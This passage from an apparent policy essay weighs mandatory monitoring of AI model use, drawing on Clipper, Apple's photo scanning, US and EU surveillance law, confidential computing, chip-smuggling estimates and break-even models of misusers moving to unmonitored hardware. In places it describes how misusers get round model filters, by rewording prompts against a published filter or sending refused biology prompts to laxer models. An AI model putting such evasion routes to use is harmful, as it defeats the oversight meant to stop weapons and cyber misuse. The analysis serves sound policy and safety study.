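One remedy is to wait for several flags before acting. But false alarms are not random, and a virologist who asks about viruses all day will set off the filter repeatedly. If they were random, someone with 100 harmless sessions would have only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. The filter may also never flag someone planning a dating scam. Counting flags requires a record that links sessions to a person, so this remedy reduces the number of conversations that reviewers read by keeping more data about everybody.

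### The Clipper chip and Apple's photo scanner

Two earlier plans to build monitoring into people's devices met similar objections, and both failed. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves and decrypt its calls.

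Each call carried a data field that identified the chip whose key the police needed. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this field, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random fields until the chip accepted one. A criminal using this method could have encrypted calls that the police could not read, while the government would still have held the keys to honest users' chips. The government eventually dropped the plan.

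People arguing about the Chip Security Act often compare location checks to Clipper, a comparison the Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects. Clipper needed new hardware, gave access to what people said, and used a secret algorithm. Location checks would do none of these things, and they would leave companies in charge of the process. These are good reasons not to call location checks a new Clipper chip. They are much weaker as a defence of monitoring what people use a model for, since a chip that passed prompts to an authority would give access to content just as Clipper did. A misuse filter would also go further than Clipper, because it has to examine everyone's prompts to find a suspect, whereas the police needed a suspect before they could listen under the Clipper plan.

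Apple's August 2021 plan is closer to an automatic filter. Before an iPhone uploaded a photo to Apple's iCloud service, software on the phone would compare it with a database of known child abuse images, using a type of hash that stays the same if someone resizes the picture. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the matching images before Apple made a report. Apple would use only entries that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied, to make it harder for one government to add other pictures.

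Within weeks, outsiders had extracted Apple's hashing software and made harmless pictures that it matched to others. Critics also argued that governments would demand additions to the database. According to the anoni.net community, security researchers concluded in a 2021 paper that on-device scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. Apple paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

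Apple's plan resembles a filter inside a protected machine, since software would examine private material on the owner's device and people would see only what it flagged. But Apple's software would have looked for copies of known images, and no comparable list of forbidden prompts exists. Someone can ask for help with a virus in countless ways, many of which a student might also use. The threshold of 30 matches made sense because an innocent person's photos would rarely match 30 times by accident, but a virologist's prompts could set off a filter 30 times in a day. Users could also have avoided Apple's scan by not uploading their photos, while a filter in the chip would apply to every prompt.

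### Compelled monitoring under US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not stop a company from reading its customers' prompts under its own rules, but a law requiring the company to read them might violate it. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that a host with no reason of its own to inspect customers' data may become the government's agent when the law requires it to do so, and its inspections would then have to meet the constitutional standard. Lu writes mainly about training, but the reasoning applies at least as well to prompts.

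Federal law requires online companies to report child abuse images if they find them, but doesn't require them to search. Several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. A duty to filter every prompt would be harder to defend, because the host would be searching on the government's orders.

If no employee reads the prompts that a filter flags, police in some states might need a warrant to read them. The Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to view files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had opened. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed similar viewing without one. Privacy advocates would probably welcome a warrant requirement, but it would slow down a scheme meant to catch misuse early.

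Metadata has weaker protection than content. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu concludes that the amendment would probably not protect a host's usage figures but would protect encrypted content. A customer might also consent to monitoring by accepting the host's terms of service, but courts disagree about whether clicking "agree" is enough.

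The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, concerned a bank robber whom police had identified from phone location records held by Google. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that the Court held by 6 votes to 3 that obtaining the records was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this search was reasonable, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains.

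An invoice for 24 chips reveals much less than a record of someone's movements, so *Chatrie* probably does not protect it. Prompts can reveal more than either, so the case for protecting them is stronger than when Lu wrote. For a law requiring gaming cards in homes to report their power draw, a closer precedent may be *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside with a thermal camera.

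The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Lu expects courts to accept a duty to report plain facts, such as a customer's name or the amount of computing used. A duty to judge whether a customer's purpose is malicious is more doubtful, because that judgment is partly opinion. Lu also argues that making a host write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech, though some scholars reply that purely functional code is not speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the courts never settled the question.

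### Compelled monitoring under EU law

European law restricts general monitoring more explicitly than US law does. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. A new EU law could make an exception, but it would have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made phone and internet companies keep metadata about everybody's communications for at least six months. Collecting only metadata is therefore legally riskier in Europe than it appears to be in the United States.

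The most similar current dispute is over "Chat Control", a proposed law against child sexual abuse online. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan what users sent. After three years of deadlock, Denmark, which then chaired the EU Council, proposed removing these compulsory orders.

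Voluntary scanning has also had trouble, because it needs an exemption from EU privacy rules. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). It lapsed in April, and EU ministers restored it in July with amendments from Parliament that exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* gives its expiry date as April 3, 2028. Companies may report a suspected case to the authorities only after a person has checked it, and the exemption does not permit scanning on the device before encryption, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

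Negotiators hope to agree on a permanent law on December 8. Parliament wants scanning limited to particular suspects and known images, with approval in advance, while at least nine governments want to let companies also look for new images and grooming. Encrypted messages are excluded only provisionally. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that civil-society groups fear the talks are bringing back more surveillance.

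These rules cover messages between people and do not directly govern prompts to a model, but they suggest that a law requiring hosts or chips to read prompts would be hard to pass. After four years, the EU has not managed to make scanning compulsory even for child abuse images, which are about the least controversial target a scanning law could have. If lawmakers treated confidential computing as they now treat encrypted messages, hosts could filter prompts sent to a managed endpoint but not those processed on confidential machines.

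### Collecting only metadata

The simplest reply to the privacy objection is that nobody needs to read prompts. Hosts could report only the type of work and the amount of computing, which Heim and colleagues would infer from records the hosts already keep. Customers would lose little privacy that they have not already given up. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar argument for location checks. It notes that the companies operating the chips already record each chip's temperature and power use, which reveal more than its approximate location would.

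Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, want on-chip software to collect only a limited set of facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. They think large AI companies may resist this less than privacy critics expect, because those companies have willingly shared safety information with governments. They also ask who the verifiers would be and how they would keep the information secure.

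Metadata can still be sensitive. Gloria Z notes that an observer may be able to identify users by matching the times of their requests with traffic on a machine, and that researchers have used a processor's performance counters to extract secrets from protected machines. Reporting only coarse daily totals would avoid most of these risks, but neither coarse nor detailed metadata distinguishes the virus group from the start-up with the chatbot. More generally, Lu points out that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the scheme is to them. Metadata may be a good compromise for enforcing a rule about large training runs. When the aim is to catch misuse of a finished model, it protects privacy mainly by leaving out the information regulators would need.

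### Filters that no person supervises

A more ambitious reply is to let software read every prompt inside a trusted execution environment, so that no person has to. Gloria Z calls the supposed conflict between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy". A user could withhold their name from the provider and still prove that they were old enough or had permission to use a model. Citizens could even use attestation to verify that their government was not using AI to spy on them.

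A protected filter would be an improvement for many people, because they could check for themselves at least part of what a provider promises about who reads their prompts. Users of ordinary hosted models today have to take those promises on trust.

Whoever writes the filter decides what counts as misuse. If a government writes it, the censorship objection applies in full. If each host writes its own, misusers can look for the laxest one. Publishing the filter would let users check that it looks only for weapons and not for banned newspapers, but it would also let the virus group test different wordings on a private copy until one got through. A secret filter avoids this, but then users know only that the machine is running the approved program, and must trust someone else about what the program looks for.

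Gloria Z suggests publishing every new version in a public log, which would make it hard to secretly give one user a special version. This would protect against secret changes, but a government that wanted to block political questions could still announce the change and require everyone to install it.

The authorities also have to decide who sees what the filter flags. If nobody does, the filter can only refuse to answer, as the hosted models did when Hugging Face asked for help. A wrongly flagged user loses an answer but keeps their privacy. The virus group also loses only an answer, and can reword the question and try again. Nobody would follow up the first attempt, whereas Anthropic's investigators did follow up in the chikungunya case.

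If people review the flags, about a million harmless conversations a day would reach them in the illustration. A second automatic system could cut that number sharply if it did not make the same mistakes as the first. Courts could also control access by requiring investigators to get a warrant before reading a flagged prompt. That seems the best arrangement available, but someone would still have to choose which flags to take to a judge, and would need a way to do so before the logs expired.

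### The same technology on either side

Confidential computing, which hides customers' work from the host, could also enforce a filter on those customers. The effect depends on who chooses the software. If customers choose it, a hospital can keep patients' records from the host and everybody else, and the virus group can hide its questions the same way. If a regulator chooses it, neither can run a model without the approved filter.

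People can support confidential computing without supporting monitoring, but companies that develop it for privacy may still build the tools a regulator needs. Gloria Z sees this as an advantage, because commercial demand pays for much of the work. A privacy advocate might be wary, because if most AI chips came to run in protected mode for their customers' benefit, a government would need little new hardware to impose a filter.

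### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement, such as that a computation followed a rule, without revealing anything else. A host could in principle use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model, or that a classifier had passed the prompt, while keeping the prompt and answer secret. Unlike attestation, this does not depend on trusting a chipmaker's keys.

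The main practical obstacle is speed. According to Gloria Z, such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours.

Faster proofs would help regulators check that hosts obey the rules, but wouldn't make misuse easier to recognise. A proof can show that a classifier labelled a prompt harmless, but not that the label was correct. The method suits rules that a computer can check exactly, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and no one has written a comparably exact definition of a dangerous question about viruses.

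### Monitoring only the most capable models

The remaining reply is to monitor fewer people. If the rules covered only models that could give serious help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, most people could keep using small models unobserved, and monitoring would prevent the most harm per person watched. Any acceptable scheme probably needs limits like these.

The limit is hard to keep in the right place because models improve so quickly. Rules that cover only the newest and strongest models will stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Rules that cover every model above a fixed level of ability will affect more ordinary users each year, eventually including people who run models on laptops and gaming cards.

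The people with the best reasons to avoid a filter also tend to need strong models. A rule aimed at dangerous hacking abilities would probably have covered GLM-5.2 when Hugging Face chose it. A rule about biology would cause the same problem for vaccine researchers.

Filtering prompts looks easiest to justify on managed endpoints. Prompts there already pass through the host's software, customers have agreed to some checks, and a filter on the strongest models would add little to what the host can see. Customers who object could still run a model themselves. The same filter would take away privacy that people now have on rented machines, and even more so on machines they own, and nobody has measured how much serious misuse it would prevent there.

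## Whether monitoring would drive use underground

People who object to a filter on a host's machines can run the model elsewhere, and so can people planning crimes. The fifth premise of the argument for monitoring is that misusers cannot easily move to unmonitored hardware. Plenty of that hardware exists, but people may not bother to use it. If many misusers did, investigators could end up knowing less about misuse than they would without a monitoring rule. There is little evidence on whether misusers would move, and most of it concerns bans on selling chips, which people may react to quite differently than they would to monitoring.

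### The displacement argument

Displacement is the movement of use from monitored to unmonitored hardware because of the monitoring. The objection based on it has five steps:

1. Monitoring burdens everyone it covers, through lost privacy, identity checks and wrongly refused requests.
2. People who mind the burden enough will look for hardware without monitoring.
3. People planning serious misuse have the most to hide, so they gain the most by leaving.
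4. Those who stay are therefore even more likely to be harmless than before.
5. Investigators lose sight of misusers they used to catch, and know less about misuse than they did without the rule.

Gomes makes a similar argument about restricting open-weight models, and quotes a prediction by Sastry and colleagues that people will try to evade controls on computing power, especially if the controls severely affect their privacy or their access to chips.

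Users who leave monitored services can use their own hardware, a host that checks very little, a supplier in a country that doesn't require monitoring, or smuggled chips. A fraudster who needs only a small model can run it on a gaming card, while smuggled chips mostly interest companies that need a lot of computing power.

The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth assumes that investigators could already see these misusers. Anthropic could see what the chikungunya researchers were doing, and it would have lost that information if they had left earlier. Nobody is watching a group that runs Kimi K3 on rented chips today. If a new rule made that group move, investigators would lose only the host's invoices and whatever they might have recovered from the host's disks with a warrant.

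### What chip smuggling shows

The best-documented evasion of AI hardware rules is the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a 2025 case in which a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men and alleged that people working for one of them had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

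Much larger cases followed. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against mixing figures from court files, trade records and statistical models, because they measure different things. For example, US prosecutors in the Supermicro case (named after the server maker) say that one company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, but that at least $510 million worth were diverted to China in a few weeks of 2025.

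Two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China differ widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports a higher figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* took a third approach, using trade records to examine shipments through Malaysia.

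| Evidence | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty pleas, October 2025 | One network's exports and attempted exports | At least $160 million |
| Supermicro indictment, March 2026 | Servers allegedly diverted to China in April and May 2025 | At least $510 million |
| Arrest of a computer dealer, October 2026 | Servers allegedly sent to China | Over $300 million |
| Trade records studied by the non-profit C4ADS | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–2025 | About $13.4 million |
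| Chinese and Malaysian customs figures, 2024–2025 | Server imports that China recorded, minus the exports that Malaysia recorded | About $3.2 billion |
| Epoch AI's model | All chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| SemiAnalysis's model | Restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China | Over 1.5 gigawatts |

Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would power between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 actual chips, though SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the period Epoch AI covers.

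The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators and journalists had found 80% of all smuggling, the total would be 375,000, but if they had found only 10%, it would be 3 million. Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates possible, with 25% as its middle value, and then adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It checked the result against a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much they trade. Anyone trying to count the people who had left a monitored service would face the same difficulty, probably without a comparable market to observe.

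The chip ban has still had an effect, which shows that a rule many people evade can limit what a country as a whole can do. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

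Monitoring would be less effective against someone who needs only one copy of a model. According to Epoch AI, 1,776 H100s from the Texas case are believed to have reached China, which is enough to run 74 copies of Kimi K3 on 24 chips each.

#### Why a ban differs from monitoring

Chip smuggling is poor evidence about how people would respond to monitoring. The buyers cannot get the chips legally, so many of them presumably turn to smugglers for computing power rather than secrecy. One order in Epoch AI's data was a $120 million purchase for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. If American companies could sell such a customer monitored chips at the normal price, it might well buy them.

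On the other hand, leaving a monitored host is far easier than smuggling. A smuggler has to buy heavy, expensive equipment, move it across borders and risk prison, while a customer who dislikes a host's filter may only have to open an account with another host. So an estimate of displacement based on smuggling could be too high or too low, depending on whether the wish to avoid monitoring is weaker or stronger than these obstacles.

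The smuggling cases are better evidence about inspections than about whether monitoring would drive use underground. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them to deceive auditors. The Chip Security Act would let exporters rely on periodic inspections, which might fail in the same way. A timed signal that only the genuine chip can sign would be harder to fake with a substitute server.

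### What happens when people are watched

Gartner (2025), a company that advises businesses on technology, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. It found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against the rules. Gomes cites this to support the idea that restricting AI use moves it elsewhere.

The result shows that workplace bans often fail to stop people using a tool they find useful. But the 69% is a share of organisations, so a company with one suspected offender counts as much as one with thousands. The figure also combines firm evidence with suspicion. Gartner's other figure, that over 40% of companies will have a security or compliance incident from unauthorised AI by 2030, is only a forecast.

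The survey also concerns public tools, many of which are themselves monitored. When an employee pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account, the employer can't see the prompt, but OpenAI may have logged it. A public chatbot would have been an odd choice for avoiding all monitoring, so these employees mostly seem to have wanted a better or more convenient tool.

Evidence from hackers is more relevant. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use programs originally built to test a company's defences, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, and the agency thinks the tools give a typical attacker no new ability. They mainly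 make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model may well go unobserved, but one who buys access from an illegal reseller may still be using a closed model. In that case the reseller hides the attacker's identity, but the prompts still pass through the developer's filters and perhaps its logs. Using a closed model through a reseller is closer to the way the chikungunya platform reached Claude than to a move underground.

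These attackers may simply have chosen the cheapest tools, so the NCSC's finding does not show that monitoring drove them away from the main providers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's comment *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence* notes that sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable ones do. That seems likely, but it is an inference about people Anthropic cannot observe.

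Unmonitored use can sometimes be detected, at least in hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch tracked such attack programs from outside and found 8,105 machines running them. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate security testers. Attacks also leave traces on victims' systems, and the NCSC wants organisations to look for them there. But designing a biological virus leaves no such trace until somebody makes it.

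The clearest example of monitoring displacing use is the chikungunya platform, which returned to Claude after its ban but sent the biology prompts Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Apparently the operator wanted the stronger model for any work it could still get past the filters, so monitoring displaced the most sensitive part of the work and left the rest where Anthropic could still monitor it. Honest users move too, as Hugging Face did when filters blocked its analysis of a break-in. These two cases cannot show what share of users would leave.

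### What it costs to leave

A misuser who leaves a closed model to avoid monitoring usually has to accept a weaker one. Open-weight models have lately been about six months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* considers this gap valuable because it gives defenders with the best closed models time to prepare.

If one host monitors an open-weight model, a misuser can move to another host, where the same weights run equally well. They lose capability only if no other suitable host or hardware is available and they must use a smaller model. Displacement is therefore a more serious problem for the proposal to monitor open-weight models than for Anthropic or OpenAI.

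Leaving monitored services has other drawbacks. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment. To the objection that only criminals would then use them, he replies that he thinks a ban would drive such models underground and make them about as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. He also argues that anyone misusing a model would still need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both.

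This is a good argument for a ban, which aims to stop ordinary companies from using the model. Monitoring works only if misusers also find going underground unattractive and stay where they can be monitored. Many probably would, because running a large model takes money and some skill, and a host that doesn't ask what its customers are doing may also shut down without warning or steal their data. But MacCarthy overstates the dependence on American companies. People share copies of weights privately, and some large models can run slowly on an ordinary server.

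How much the costs deter people depends on the kind of misuse. A small-time fraudster with a gaming card pays almost nothing extra. A hacker who needs a large model loses more by giving up a cheap managed endpoint. The virus group would already pay about $4,800 to rent its chips, compared with $45 on a managed endpoint. If an unmonitored host charged double, as some chip smugglers do, the group would pay $9,600. That price would deter a curious teenager, but not a group that can afford a laboratory.

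#### Gomes's comparison of three policies

Gomes compares what would remain visible under three policies:

| Policy | What Gomes expects |
|---|---|
| Restrict access and offer no supervised alternative | Demand moves to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware |
| Restrict access but offer monitored, subsidised cloud services | More use stays where someone can audit it, though people determined to evade oversight still leave |
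| Leave weights open and put safeguards in the chips | Models spread widely, while the hardware checks that users comply |

The comparison is useful because it treats price as part of the policy. If monitored computing is cheaper than unmonitored computing, most people have a reason to keep using it. Gomes also warns that overly strict rules would cause false alarms and compliance costs that push users away. A provider whose filter keeps blocking a vaccine laboratory could lose it as a customer without catching any misuse.

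His ranking rests on reasoning, since nobody has tested the three policies against each other. Some evidence does support his view that governed access keeps more use visible than restriction does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. It attributed the uncertainty mainly to smuggling and to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and recommended know-your-customer checks to give the US government a clearer view. The chip ban kept many chips out of China but gave the government little information about the rest.

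However, the people Gomes expects to leave under the second policy are the people it is most important to monitor for misuse. He compares the slow replacement of old chips to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That treaty could do a lot of good while old equipment was still in use, because the damage depended on the total amount of the chemicals. Covering only some AI chips would likewise help limit total fraud, but it would help much less against a weapons project that needs one copy of one model.

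### A break-even case

How much displacement a monitoring rule can tolerate depends on how many misusers investigators would catch without it. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the share of misusers caught by voluntary monitoring, *p*<sub>1</sub> the share caught by mandatory monitoring among those who stay, and *d* the share who leave because of the mandate. The mandate catches more misusers as long as:

(1 − *d*) × *p*<sub>1</sub> > *p*<sub>0</sub>

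which is the same as:

*d* < 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose, purely for illustration, that voluntary monitoring catches 20% of misusers and mandatory monitoring would catch 50% of those who stay. The break-even point is then 1 − 20 ÷ 50, or 60%. With 1,000 misusers, the results look like this:

| Share who leave | Misusers who stay | Caught under the mandate | Caught under voluntary monitoring |
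|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 30% | 700 | 350 | 200 |
| 60% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 200 |

So the mandate can drive away more than half of all misusers and still catch more than before. This is a strong argument against rejecting the proposal just because it would cause some displacement. But it depends on the mandate being much better than what it replaces. If mandatory monitoring caught only 25% of those who stayed, the break-even point would fall to 20%. A rule that added only a little metadata to existing logs might bring an improvement that small.

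On machines that nobody monitors now, *p*<sub>0</sub> is close to zero and the break-even point is close to 100%, so catching just a few misusers would be a gain even if nearly everyone else left. The displacement argument is therefore weaker against monitoring rented machines, where the privacy objection is stronger, than against putting new burdens on services that already catch misusers.

#### Counting harm as well as people

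The formula gives every misuser equal weight. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are petty fraudsters and 100 are planning something much worse. Voluntary monitoring catches 20% of each group, or 180 fraudsters and 20 serious misusers. Under the mandate, 30% of the fraudsters and 90% of the serious misusers leave, and monitoring catches half of those who remain, or 315 fraudsters and five serious misusers. Only 36% of all misusers have left, which is well below the break-even point, and the total caught rises by 60%. But the number of serious misusers caught, which matters most, falls from 20 to five.

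This result depends on serious misusers having used the voluntary service. If most of them already avoid it, voluntary monitoring might catch only two of the 100, and catching five under the mandate would be an improvement. The cases Anthropic found suggest that some serious misusers do not avoid it, perhaps because they want the best model or do not expect anyone to notice them.

#### Deterrence

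Some misusers might give up instead of moving. If *g* is the share who do, and preventing misuse counts as much as catching a misuser, the mandate does better when:

*g* + (1 − *g* − *d*) × *p*<sub>1</sub> > *p*<sub>0</sub>

If 10% of misusers give up and the original figures of 20% and 50% still apply, the share who can leave before the mandate does worse rises from 60% to 70%. Of the 1,000 misusers, 100 give up, 700 leave, and the mandate catches 100 of the remaining 200.

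Deterrence is hard to measure because a host can see that someone has stopped sending prompts, but not whether they gave up or moved elsewhere. Either would reduce the number of flags, so a government could easily mistake displacement for success.

#### When honest users leave

When honest users leave, the filter has fewer harmless conversations to flag by mistake, but unmonitored use becomes less suspicious. Suppose a million honest people use the same services as the 1,000 misusers, and 600 misusers leave. If 1% of the honest users leave too, the unmonitored group has 10,600 members, and about one in 18 is a misuser. If 20% leave, the group has 200,600 members, and only about one in 330 is a misuser.

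If few honest users moved to unmonitored hosts, an investigator could treat the use of one as a weak clue. If many did, it would be almost useless as a clue, and following it up would mean investigating hundreds of innocent people for every misuser. A monitoring scheme gives misusers a reason to move to unmonitored hosts, and if it also annoys honest users enough that they move, the misusers will be harder to identify there.

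### The incentives of chipmakers and hosts

Chipmakers fear that monitoring will reduce their sales. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Chip Security Act appeared to have added to Chinese authorities' doubts about the security of Nvidia's chips, although the bill required neither kill switches nor backdoors. For Nvidia, location checks raised the same problem as backdoors because either might lead foreign customers to stop trusting its products. Gomes cites Heim's warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

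Buyers who want to switch have limited options for now. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, US controls on chipmaking equipment make Chinese chips expensive to produce in large numbers, and their software is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The threat to switch may be more credible for running finished models, which takes fewer chips working together. Moonshot has already tested Kimi K3 on chips from other makers. Compulsory monitoring would also give buyers a new reason to accept worse software.

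Nvidia has less business to lose in China than it once did. According to Eastland, its less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Its fears about losing trust now mostly concern customers elsewhere. The smuggling cases have also made it riskier for Nvidia to know too little about where its chips go. The company may now prefer requiring customers to use a tracking tool to facing stricter export rules. The same argument would be hard to make for reading customers' prompts, since export investigators are not asking Nvidia what its customers' models produce.

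Nvidia first made its tracking service optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an optional tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia then added an incentive by requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join the service to become official partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The company's wider requirement for some overseas hosts followed at the end of November.

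A reward like this could also keep hosts in a misuse-monitoring scheme. A host that checks its customers strictly may lose some of them, including honest ones, to laxer competitors. Faster delivery of new chips would make up for some of that loss. But the reward works only while Nvidia's chips are scarce, and a host that already has enough old ones can ignore it. A legal mandate would apply to every host in a country, but they would all still be at a disadvantage against hosts abroad.

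### A mandate in one country

Governments that host data centres have similar reasons to avoid strict monitoring. A country that adopts it may lose business to a neighbour that does not, and would bear the cost of enforcing a rule that mostly protects other people. Trade figures for Malaysia suggest how easily one country's records can miss goods that another's include. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

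The United States cannot rely on Chinese authorities to enforce its chip rules. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted American chips is not illegal inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China discourages companies from buying American AI chips to help its own chipmakers, but often ignores smuggled ones. Some Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz describes an analysis of published weights that found signs that Moonshot and DeepSeek had trained recent models on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. The US government's November rules on remote access are meant to stop developers from using restricted chips this way.

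The United States can still extend a rule beyond its borders because other countries depend on its chips. The Match Act, another bill in the defence package that Congress is about to consider, shows one way to do this for chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports that US officials would first negotiate with key allies and then impose the controls outside the United States. Congress could try the same with monitoring, and make it a condition of supplying chips to foreign hosts. That would cover many of the hosts that someone misusing a model might otherwise turn to, but not data centres that run on Chinese chips or hosts that already have the American chips they need.

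MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real gap in enforcement, and wants to close it by working with China. The American and Chinese governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. He thinks they could do the same against cyberattacks and biological weapons if the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. He also thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model sold in the United States had to meet American safety rules. Such an agreement seems more likely for biological weapons than for hacking, because each government has reasons to keep using its own hackers. It would require each side to monitor its own hosts, because China is unlikely to let an American chipmaker monitor Chinese ones.
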